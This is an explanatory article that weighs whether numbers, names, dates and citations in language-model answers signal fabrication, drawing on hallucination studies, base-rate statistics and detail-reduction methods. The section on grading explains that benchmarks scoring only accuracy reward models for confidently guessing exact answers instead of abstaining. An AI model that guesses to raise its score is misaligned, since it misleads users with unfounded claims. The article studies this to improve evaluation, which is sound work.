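# Do numbers, names and citations signal fabrication in AI answers?

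## What does it mean for detail to predict fabrication?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting text one fragment at a time, and they sometimes produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. The cases people remember tend to be specific, such as a court ruling that was never issued, a paper whose DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) leads nowhere, or a percentage to one decimal place with no study behind it. This has led to a common rule of thumb that an answer packed with numbers, names and citations deserves more suspicion than a vague one. If the rule held, it would help people and programs decide what to check, since they can't check everything. But the rule can mean several different things, and people often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

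Take a made-up answer to a question about road pricing:

> Congestion charging reduces traffic in city centres. London introduced its charge on 17 February 2004, and traffic inside the zone fell by 31.4% within a year (Harwick and Lindqvist, 2005, *Journal of Urban Tolling*).

It contains four specific details: the name London, the date, the percentage and the citation, counted as one. A specific detail is a number, date, proper name, quotation, citation or web address that someone can check against the world. To judge the answer, a checker would split it into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, a method for scoring long answers, call these pieces atomic facts. Here there are six:

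1. Congestion charging reduces traffic in city centres.
2. London introduced a congestion charge.
3. The London charge began on 17 February 2004.
4. Traffic inside the zone fell within a year.
5. The fall was 31.4%.
6. Harwick and Lindqvist published an article on this in the *Journal of Urban Tolling* in 2005.

Detail density is the number of specific details per claim or per hundred words. Here it is about 0.67 per claim, or 12 per hundred words.

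Claims 1, 2 and 4 are true. Claim 3 is about a real charge but gets its starting date wrong by a year (it began in February 2003). For claims 5 and 6, the article, the journal and the measurement behind the figure do not exist. A detail that corresponds to nothing real is a fabrication, and a false statement about something real is an error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the example of Google's chatbot Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first images of a planet outside the solar system. This was an error in this sense, because the telescope and the images both exist.

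Errors about real subjects can outnumber fabrications. *FactNet* (2026) turned entries from a large database of facts into questions, such as when a given person was born. Among the false answers, 34% confused one entity with another of a similar name, 28% gave the wrong date (such as a death date for a birth date) and 24% distorted a number. Every question concerned a real subject, so the test left little room for fabrication. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) calls the harder cases relational. For example, an answer might say that a real scientist was elected to a real academy when no such election took place. Looking up each name separately would not reveal the error.

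Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. Min and colleagues compute it as a plain ratio,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of claims in the answer and $s$ is the number of those that a chosen body of evidence, such as Wikipedia, supports. The London answer scores 3/6. Every claim carries the same weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, spells out, so the invented article costs no more than the slip of a year. Now delete the date, the percentage and the citation. Three true claims remain and precision rises to 1, although a reader learns less. Min and colleagues acknowledge the problem: their score ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model can improve it by writing fewer facts.

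### Three questions that sound like one

"Detailed answers are less reliable" could mean that a claim with a date or a percentage is false more often than a claim without one (the claim question). It could also mean that answers with a high detail density have a higher share of false claims (the share question), or that they are more likely to contain at least one false claim (the any-error question).

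The answer to the any-error question can be yes even when the answer to the other two is no. Suppose that every claim a model writes, vague or detailed, independently has a 5% chance of being false. An answer with four claims then has a 19% chance of containing a falsehood, and one with twenty claims has a 64% chance, even though each claim is equally reliable.

A similar pattern appears in real use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the 2025 release of GPT-5, shows nearly the same share of incorrect claims for o3 (12.7%) and GPT-4o (12.9%). But o3 averaged 7.7 correct claims per answer against GPT-4o's 6.8, and 22.0% of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. That last gap is small and may be noise, but it fits what Techzine reported from OpenAI's earlier documentation of o3, that the model makes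 more claims overall and so makes both more correct and more incorrect ones. Karo Zieminski, a newsletter writer, relays a more pronounced case from OpenAI's system card (its safety and performance report) for GPT-5.5. Accuracy on single claims improved by about 23% over the previous model, but the chance of any mistake in an answer improved by only 3%, because the new model put more facts into each answer.

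The independence assumption is too pessimistic, though. At o3's error rate and roughly nine claims per answer, independent errors would put a false claim in about 70% of answers. OpenAI's figure is 22%, partly because it counts only major errors, but errors also cluster. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on questions about a collection of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. The answers with hallucinations contained an average of four for Google's Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. When errors cluster, extra claims raise the share of answers with at least one error more slowly than they would if errors were independent.

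The claim question and the share question can have opposite answers. For example, a model might make 80% of its claims detailed on familiar topics, where 4% of the detailed claims and 1% of the vague ones are false. On obscure topics, it might make only 20% of its claims detailed, with 30% of the detailed claims and 10% of the vague ones false. On both kinds of topic, detailed claims are more likely to be false than vague ones. But the answers on familiar topics, which are more detailed, have 3.4% false claims overall, while the answers on obscure topics have 14%. Anyone who sorted this model's answers by how detailed they are would conclude that detail is a sign of accuracy.

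### Base rate, likelihood ratio and AUROC

How strongly a feature predicts falsehood is separate from how common falsehood is. The base rate is the share of all claims (or references) that are false, whether or not they show a warning sign. Suppose a checker has 1,000 claims and 100 are false, a base rate of 10%. Specific details appear in 60 of the 100 false claims and in 360 of the 900 true ones.

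| | False | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a specific detail | 60 | 360 | 14.3% |
| Claims without | 40 | 540 | 6.9% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the feature is among false claims than among true ones. Here it is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. If the ratio were 1, the feature would not help the checker tell false claims from true ones. Before the checker looks at detail, the odds that a claim is false are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds for a detailed claim, which are 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6. This is the 14.3% probability in the table.

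The same odds ratio of 1.5 raises the error rate by different amounts at different base rates. OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and at that base rate a detailed claim would have a 6.6% chance of being incorrect. At GPT-4o's base rate of 12.9%, the chance would be 18%. The base rate also depends on the sample. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and it cautions that error rates on those conversations should be far higher than in ordinary use.

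AUROC (some papers write AUC) is the chance that a score ranks a random false item above a random true one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. If the only score is "has a specific detail", a false claim in the example outranks a true one in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and ties with it in 48%, so the AUROC is 0.60. Obeso and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on a language model's internal activations to flag hallucinated names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Their best probe for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported details, it caught 72% of the hallucinated ones, a likelihood ratio of about 7. If 10% of details were hallucinated, more than half of its flags would be on true details, and they consider it too unreliable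 for production use.

### Standalone evidence, amplifier or neither

A fact-checking system rarely has detail alone to go on. It may also know that the topic is obscure, that the model gives a different answer when someone repeats the question, or that a claim is not grounded, meaning that nobody can trace it to a source that the model retrieved or was given. What detail adds to such signs is easiest to state as an equation. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is false, let $D$ be 1 if the claim contains a specific detail and 0 if not, and let $S$ be 1 if the other warning sign is present:

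$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bD + cS + d\,(D \times S)$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of falsehood. The constant $a$ sets the level for a vague claim with no warning sign, and $c$ is the effect of the other sign on a vague claim. Detail is standalone evidence if $b$ is not zero, so that it changes the probability of falsehood even with the other known signals held fixed. It is an amplifier if $d$ is not zero, so that its effect depends on the other sign, and in the case of interest is larger when that sign is present. It is neither if both are zero. With $a = -3$ and $c = 1$, the probabilities of falsehood come out as follows:

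| Role of detail | No other sign: vague → detailed | Other sign present: vague → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ($b=0$, $d=0$) | 4.7% → 4.7% | 11.9% → 11.9% |
| Standalone evidence ($b=1$, $d=0$) | 4.7% → 11.9% | 11.9% → 26.9% |
| Amplifier ($b=0$, $d=1$) | 4.7% → 4.7% | 11.9% → 26.9% |

Detail can play both roles at once. $b$ can also be negative, in which case detail is a reason for trust. In the standalone row, $d$ is zero, so detail raises the log-odds of fabrication by the same amount with or without the other sign. In percentage points, however, it adds 7 without the other sign and 15 with it, so someone who compares raw percentages could mistake this for amplification.

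Leaving out $S$ also distorts $b$. In the example of familiar and obscure topics, $b$ is about 1.4 on either kind of topic. If we pool equal numbers of claims from both and ignore the topic, 9.2% of detailed claims are false, compared with 8.2% of vague ones, and $b$ falls to 0.13. The effect nearly disappears because the model is vaguer on obscure topics, where its claims are more often false.

Triage means choosing which claims to check first, before deciding whether they are true. A checker may reasonably start with citations because they are easy to look up, even if $b$ and $d$ are both zero.

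Some developers build the assumption that detail signals fabrication into their scores instead of estimating whether it does. In *Hallucination Mitigation using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks*, Gosmar and Dahl (2025) defined a "Total Hallucination Score" that rises with the number of fact-like claims per hundred words, which amounts to setting $b$ above zero by hand. This made sense for their prompts, which asked about invented kingdoms and lost libraries, where any fact-like claim is suspect. References to evidence originally lowered the score, but Gosmar and Dahl reversed that sign in a November 2026 revision, arguing that citing evidence for something that does not exist is worse than merely asserting it.

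The score does not transfer well between subjects. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) applied a version of it to questions about medicine and voting. On medicine, a physician's answers averaged 14.93 fact-like claims per hundred words and GPT-3.5 Turbo's averaged 4.97, so by this measure the physician was the greater hallucination risk. On voting, the model scored slightly higher than the human expert, at 11.60 to 10.71.

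Gosmar and Dahl later tested the score's components against human judgment. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), three people labelled 93 answers to prompts built around invented claims and found that 10 presented the invention as real. Claim density, as scored by two independent AI judges, had rank correlations of −0.19 and −0.15 with the human labels, neither reliably different from zero. If the negative sign means anything, denser answers endorsed the invention slightly less. With only 10 bad answers and moderate agreement among the annotators, this doesn't prove that $b$ is zero, but it leaves the score's positive weight on claim density unsupported.

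### Why a pile of fabrications is not enough

To show that detail is standalone evidence, a study needs both detailed and vague claims, with true and false ones in each group, and a record of the other warning signs for every claim. Showing that detail amplifies another warning sign takes more data, because the study must compare the effect of detail with and without that sign. If 5% of claims are false, 1,000 claims include about 50 false ones, spread over the four combinations of detail and the other sign. Showing that detail is neither takes the most data, because the estimates of $b$ and $d$ must be both close to zero and precise. A non-significant result from a small study does not show that detail has no effect.

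Collections of known fabrications, such as the well-known ones of invented court cases, contain no true claims for comparison. A collection might show that, say, 95% of invented citations include a year and page numbers. But if 95% of real citations do too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and these details don't help distinguish invented citations from real ones. These collections also include only the fabrications somebody caught. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed AI answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination, and one spotted a bad citation only because it garbled the expert's own name. With a checklist, five found faulty citations. Collections of fabrications probably overstate how specific fabrications are, because specific falsehoods are easier to catch.

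Adding true claims afterwards partly fixes this. A study that collects, say, 500 false and 500 true claims can estimate the likelihood ratio, the AUROC and the coefficients $b$, $c$ and $d$, if both groups come from the same kind of answers. It cannot estimate the base rate, because the researchers chose the proportion of false claims.

Testing whether detail predicts fabrication also requires comparing detailed claims with vague ones. Obeso and colleagues labelled both supported and hallucinated details, so their data can be used to compare dates with names. But they scored only details, and they told the models to supply as many as possible, so the data contain no vague claims. The labels are also biased towards "hallucinated", because the instructions to the AI annotator include the line "Be skeptical and cautious about highly specific or obscure claims", and any detail the annotator could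 not verify counted as hallucinated. In a check with planted errors, the annotator caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

The definition of hallucination can also bias the result. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts a confident wrong answer as a hallucination but a hesitant wrong answer as only an error. If confident answers also tend to be more specific, detail will predict hallucination on this benchmark whether or not specific answers are more often wrong. Norman and colleagues' definition has the opposite bias. It includes statements that lack a source, so adding a relevant citation to a true claim can stop it from being counted as a hallucination. Labels can test whether detail predicts falsehood only if the people or programs assigning them ignore how specific, confident or well referenced a claim looks.

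## Why might a more specific claim be more likely to be false?

The suspicion of detail has a basis in probability. Anyone born on 14 March 1941 was born in 1941. Whenever the first claim is true, the second is true as well, so the first cannot be the more probable of the two. In general, if claim $A$ implies claim $B$, then

$$P(A) \le P(B).$$

The same rule applies when a sentence combines several facts. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, use the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". The sentence gives her nationality, profession and date of birth, so it can't be more probable than the least certain of those facts. Removing detail can also turn a false claim into a true one. Goren and colleagues point out that Bard's false claim about the James Webb telescope would have been correct without the word "first".

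### How much probability an exact date costs

Suppose someone asks a model 100 times for the birth date of a minor composer, and we treat the share of answers giving each date as the probability the model assigns to it. Thirty answers give 14 March 1941, 15 give other days in that month, 37 give dates in other months of 1941, 8 give dates in other years of the 1940s, and 10 give dates outside that decade.

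| Claim | Answers that agree | Probability that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 14 March 1941 | 30 | 70% |
| Born in March 1941 | 30 + 15 = 45 | 55% |
| Born in 1941 | 45 + 37 = 82 | 18% |
| Born in the 1940s | 82 + 8 = 90 | 10% |

The exact date is the model's best single guess, and it is still probably wrong. Most of the added risk comes from naming the month. If all 100 answers had given the same day, every row would be 100 and the detail would add no risk. If the answers had been scattered over a century, even the decade would probably be wrong. Vagueness therefore helps most when a model has only partial information about the item. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, illustrate this with answers about Einstein's birth that give different days and months but the same year, 1879. They also distinguish vagueness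 from hedging. Adding "probably" to a full date leaves the claim unchanged, and the reader can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

A correct date always includes a correct year, so the order of the rows holds for truth as well as for belief. The percentages are less reliable, because a model can repeat the same false date every time. Ellinger and Groh therefore use agreement between answers only to measure confidence, and check correctness against outside references.

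### Facts that appear only once in training

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only guess them if they weren't in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real birthday is in autumn, so all three answers would still have been false if they had named only the season.

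Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should make errors like these. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. The proof assumes an idealised world:

- Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a fixed set, independently of every other question. A birthday has 365 possible answers, of which 364 are wrong.
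- The training text contains no errors, although it may sometimes answer "I don't know".
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The model later faces questions with the same frequencies as in training.

A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, leaving aside any "I don't know". The singleton rate $sr$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

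$$\text{err} \ \ge\ sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares the model's own output with real training text, and is the difference in how often each contains answers to which the model gives more than a threshold probability (1/364 for birthdays). Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text.

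In the birthday example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so base models should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives a floor of 18%. With one million, the floor is only 8%, because the third term is still large. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to $sr$, so no one could raise the floor much above $sr$.

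The singleton rate is the share of a sample made up of examples that appear only once. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, it roughly equals the probability that the next example will be one not yet seen. If a fifth of the birthday examples appear only once, roughly a fifth of new birthday questions will be about people missing from the data, and a guess about any of them will be wrong 364 times in 365. The model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then its answers would no longer match the text it learned from.

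So the theorem ties errors to rarity and the absence of a pattern, and detail matters only indirectly. The names of national capitals are specific details too, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, that models rarely get them wrong, because every capital appears many times in training. The number of possible answers also affects the bound. If the question asks only for the month of birth, there are 11 wrong answers, the second term grows to 18 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum error rate nearly disappears. But a model with no information about the person would still guess the wrong month 11 times in 12, so being slightly vaguer helps little.

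The theorem applies only to well-calibrated base models. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and later training can move a chatbot toward this behavior.

### Grading that rewards an exact guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks work against such training. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns none, so even a guess that is very unlikely to be correct raises the expected score. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined in the 2025 paper grade answers as simply right or wrong.

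This explains why a model would guess instead of abstaining. To explain why it would give a day instead of a year, the grader must also refuse credit for the year. The composer example shows how much depends on this. The table below compares a grader that accepts only the full date with the score that Ellinger and Groh use, in which a wrong answer costs one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a correct answer earns

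$$G = \frac{\ln(1000/w)}{\ln(1000 \times 365)},$$

where $w$ is the length in years of the period that the answer names. A correct day earns 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct decade 0.36.

| Answer | Probability that it is true | Average score, full date required | Average score, Ellinger and Groh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1941 | 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| March 1941 | 45% | 0 | −0.22 |
| 1941 | 82% | 0 | 0.26 |
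| The 1940s | 90% | 0 | 0.22 |
| I don't know | – | 0 | 0 |

With the same belief, the best answer changes from the exact day to the year.

Published scores show that measuring accuracy alone rewards guessing. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This reduced all four models' errors but also their correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing improves the expected score only when the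 model is more than $t$ confident. A threshold of 75%, for example, corresponds to a penalty of 3 points.

These results don't show how much of the detail in chatbot answers comes from grading. Human preferences may also contribute. Goren and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots, and people and models that grade factual answers, are often told to prefer the more specific response.

### Methods that trade detail for reliability

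If vaguer versions of a claim are more likely to be true, a program can remove detail until an answer is reliable enough. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They sampled 100 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, started with the largest group and widened it by adding the closest alternatives. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring years are easier to cover with one sensible claim. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer claim for each wider group.

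The last step is to decide how many of the 100 answers a claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues chose this number on half of the questions, using a statistical test that guarantees a chosen accuracy with high probability on similar questions, and checked the result on the other half. On SimpleQA and on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. They also report that a small model can beat GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA in this way. However, they compared the small model's vague answers with GPT-4o's precise ones, and they had changed the grading instructions so as not to penalize vagueness.

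The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so single rewrites can fail. When asked for Pepi Litman's birthplace, the model wrongly answered Kyiv, and the vaguer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained to rewrite claims changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to a claim about the year 1994. At a stricter setting, it wrote that Díaz was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". This is vaguer but doesn't follow from the original date, so the inequality at the start of this section gives no reason to think it more probable. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts cannot ensure that each claim implies the next, which is partly why they test the whole procedure against data.

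Making doubtful claims vaguer can also preserve more information than deleting them. Goren and colleagues had models state their confidence in every claim of a long answer, then replaced each doubtful claim with the most specific version that passed a confidence threshold. Across five models and two benchmarks, this balanced errors and retained information better than deletion, by up to 35.61% on their summary measure.

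Ellinger and Groh trained models to choose how much detail to give. For each question about a person's birth or death, they sampled 20 answers and found the most specific date or place that at least 16 of them agreed on. They trained the model to give that answer, or to say "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common. Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points across four models. Part of the gain is automatic, because a correct year counts as accurate even when the reference gives the full date. But on the score that rewards information, the three smaller models also did better than they would have with all their answers cut to the best single level of detail. That comparison matters because vagueness alone can make a weak system look trustworthy, as *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns.

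Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, remove claims instead of rewriting them. With their method, Factuality-Controlled Generation, a user can request a biography in which, say, at least 90% of the claims are correct. To make training examples, they split biographies written by Mistral-7B, another small open model, into claims. They asked the same model whether each claim was true and used the probability it gave the word "True" as its confidence. They deleted the least confident claims until the share of correct claims reached the target, and trained the model on the shortened biographies. They tested it on 183 other people, and the table shows the share of biographies that met each target.

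| Target precision | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Telling the model to include only what it was confident about did not help, but training raised the share of fully supported biographies from 0% to 23.6%. At the 80% target, about five more biographies met the target than with no instruction. The last column also rises where one would expect it to fall. A biography with no errors also meets the 90% target, so requests for 100% produced more biographies above 90% than requests for 90% did. The model seems to have learned to be especially careful at the top setting more than to follow the requested percentage. The method also ranks claims by the model's confidence, regardless of how detailed they are, so its results cannot show whether detailed claims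 are less reliable.

### Detail as a sign of memory

A model may also supply detail because it has memorized the item well, in which case detail would be a reason for trust. Academic references are a useful test because they have many small parts and some papers appear in training text far more often than others. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) had GPT-4.1 list five papers on each of 20 computer science topics without a search engine, then checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

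Niimi used a paper's citation count to estimate how often its details appear in the training data. Among the references to real papers, similarity to the true record rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. For one paper on image recognition with more than 75,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced all 12 authors. A model is very unlikely to guess such a list correctly, so the detail here reflects memory.

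A model needs more repetition to recall some parts of a reference than others. Accuracy on titles and first authors improved at fairly low citation counts, but accuracy on co-authors and journal names began to rise only at around 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year barely correlated with citations (0.04). Niimi suggests that the model supplies a plausible year for the topic instead of recalling the paper's own. A reference can therefore combine a remembered title with a guessed year.

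A model can get details wrong even for a heavily cited paper. Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces the bibliographic records of papers with more than roughly 1,200 citations almost word for word. That threshold comes from the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect records, and Niimi's own examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. For the paper with 12,218, the model gave the correct title and first author but the wrong year, journal, volume and pages. For the one with 19,612, it combined the author list of a well-known paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, with a title that sounds like a survey. Niimi attributes this to confusion between several famous papers with similar titles.

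Detail is evidence that a model remembers something only if the model leaves detail out when it doesn't remember. Niimi's prompt told GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure, and one wholly invented reference lacks a volume and page numbers. But the four error cases that Niimi compares with the true records all include a volume and page numbers, and all the volume and page numbers are wrong. Training can strengthen the link between detail and knowledge. After Ellinger and Groh trained four models, all four gave less specific answers more often on questions where the original model had been less confident. An exact date from a model trained this way is a sign of confidence, but a model that has learned to guess on exams may give an exact date even when it is unsure.

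A specific claim is guaranteed to be no more probable than a vaguer one only if it implies the vaguer one. For example, "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" cannot be more probable than "Einstein was born in 1879". But it can easily be more probable than "the composer was born in 1941", which had an 82% chance of being true in the example above, because Einstein's birthday appears so often in training text that models seldom get it wrong. The detailed and vague claims that a checker compares in an answer rarely imply one another, so only measurement can show which kind is false more often.

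## Are numbers, names and dates wrong more often than other words?

The most detailed count comes from HalluEntity, a dataset that labels each part of 157 AI-written biographies, down to single words, as correct or false. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built it for *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, to test whether a model's uncertainty can identify its false words. They found that 36.2% of numbers and 30.9% of proper nouns were false, compared with 11.7% of prepositions. Named entities (names, dates and quantities that language software can tag automatically) were false nearly twice as often as the rest of the text. But the rest of the text includes words like "he" and "in", which are hard to get wrong. Most of the difference disappears when we compare names and numbers with common nouns.

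### How each word got its label

Yeh and colleagues started from claims in ChatGPT's biographies, which Min and colleagues had labelled for FActScore by whether the person's Wikipedia page supported them. ChatGPT was asked about 183 people and refused to answer for 26, which left 157 biographies. GPT-4o split these into 18,785 units averaging 1.63 words, and Yeh and colleagues checked and corrected the result. About 15% of the units were false. Yeh and colleagues call every unit an "entity", even the word "is". *Enoki* (2026), which evaluates a hallucination detector on the same dataset, more accurately describes the units as entities, predicates and phrase groups.

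The difficult step is turning labels on claims into labels on words. For example, one sentence says a man was born on 9 March 1941 in Ramos Mejia. It yields a true claim about the date and a false one about the place. The claims differ only in those details, so the date counts as correct and the place as false. Everything else, including "he" and "was born", counts as correct. If no other claim has a similar structure, the claim's most informative units take its label and the rest count as correct.

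These rules partly determine which kinds of words get labeled false. Suppose a biography says that a chemist won a real prize in a year when someone else won it. No single word in that claim is false on its own, but the false label will usually go to the prize or the year, and hardly ever to "won". The rules count neutral words as correct. Prepositions are still labeled false 11.7% of the time, presumably because some sit inside longer units that share one label.

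Two other choices raise the number of claims labeled false. A claim counts as false if the Wikipedia page doesn't support it, even if it is true. This probably affects small details most, because an encyclopedia article is more likely to omit a minor award than a person's profession. Claims unrelated to the person, 8.3% of the total, also count as false.

### Names and numbers against common nouns

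A labelled example in GPT-4o's instructions shows the problem with the comparison. It is a two-sentence biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew, divided into 28 units. Five are named entities: her name, "American", her date of birth, "Cleveland, Ohio" and "the late 1960s". Three of the five are labelled false (60%), compared with one of the other 23 (4%). But those 23 include five punctuation marks and words such as "is", "an" and "and". Only five are nouns or noun phrases ("actress", "singer", "acting career", "television shows" and "films"), and one of those, "singer", is labelled false (20%).

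The same dilution affects the whole dataset. Text outside named entities makes up 73.8% of the words and has an error rate of 18.2%. Common nouns make up 17.5% of the words and have an error rate of 33.6%. If we assume that all common nouns lie outside named entities, which should be nearly right, the error rate for the rest of the ordinary text is

$$\frac{73.8 \times 0.182 - 17.5 \times 0.336}{73.8 - 17.5} = \frac{7.55}{56.3} \approx 13.4\%.$$

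So ordinary text has a low average error rate because its verbs, pronouns and other small words are rarely false. Its nouns are false about as often as names are. The next table gives the figures for each word class. Odds are the share of false words divided by the share of correct ones.

| Word class | Share of all words | False | Odds of being false | Odds ratio against common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
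| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% | 0.362 / 0.638 = 0.567 | 1.12 |
| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% | 0.336 / 0.664 = 0.506 | 1 |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% | 0.309 / 0.691 = 0.447 | 0.88 |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% | 0.289 / 0.711 = 0.406 | 0.80 |
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 11.7% | 0.117 / 0.883 = 0.133 | 0.26 |

It is fairer to compare names and numbers with common nouns than with words like "in", because common nouns also carry content that can be false. Someone deciding what to check needs to know whether "Cleveland" is riskier than "singer". The odds of being false are about a tenth lower for proper nouns than for common nouns, and about a tenth higher for numbers. In the equation for standalone evidence, $b$ would be about −0.12 for proper nouns and 0.11 for numbers. Comparing numbers with prepositions would instead give an odds ratio of 4.3 and a $b$ of about 1.5.

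Even the small excess of errors in numbers may be due to chance. Of the roughly 30,600 words in the biographies, about 1,350 are numbers and 5,400 are common nouns. The gap of 2.6 percentage points between their error rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points if we treat every word as independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the words in a unit share one label. If only the day in "November 21, 1942" is wrong, the year counts as false too. Obeso and colleagues make a similar point about "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be incorrect.

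The result for proper nouns has a bias in the other direction. Only 13.4% of the words in people's names were false, the lowest rate of any kind of named entity, and Yeh and colleagues give a likely reason: they had used biographies of specific people, so the prompt had already supplied the name. A model that repeats it correctly hasn't recalled anything. Suppose that a fifth of the proper nouns were in people's names. The error rate for the remaining proper nouns would then be

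$$\frac{30.9 - 0.2 \times 13.4}{0.8} \approx 35.3\%,$$

and their odds ratio against common nouns would be 1.08 instead of 0.88. A larger share would raise it further. It is therefore safer to conclude that names and common nouns fail at similar rates than that names are more reliable.

Position in the sentence makes a much bigger difference than any of this. The error rate was 9% for the first six words of a sentence, 36% for the last six and 25% for the words in between, so the odds of an error were almost six times higher at the end than at the beginning. Biographical sentences tend to open with the subject's name or a pronoun, followed by a verb, and to put places, dates and employers later. The last words could therefore be wrong more often because they contain more details, or details could be wrong more often because they come late, after the model has started a sentence that it can't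 finish correctly. Yeh and colleagues report position and word class separately, so telling these explanations apart would require comparing names with common nouns at the same point in a sentence.

### A second ranking of entity types

A more recent analysis also links numbers to false claims. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of factual and deliberately altered examples in English and Chinese. To decide what kinds of errors to plant, the researchers examined the errors that models make on their own. They tagged the named entities in each claim and calculated how often each type appeared in a false claim. Numbers and dates had the highest rates, and the rates for people and man-made objects were also notable.

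This evidence is only partly independent of HalluEntity. Qiu and colleagues describe the analysis as based on FActScore, but the texts come from elsewhere. The English ones are biographies from HALoGEN, a 2025 collection of outputs from various models. For the Chinese ones, the team had several models describe 90 subjects, chosen evenly from obscure, moderately popular and very popular Wikipedia entries. The result for numbers is therefore not specific to one version of ChatGPT. But the two teams used nearly the same method. Both worked from claims checked against Wikipedia and tagged words with spaCy. If Wikipedia pages omit true dates more often than true professions, for example, both studies will make dates look less reliable than they are.

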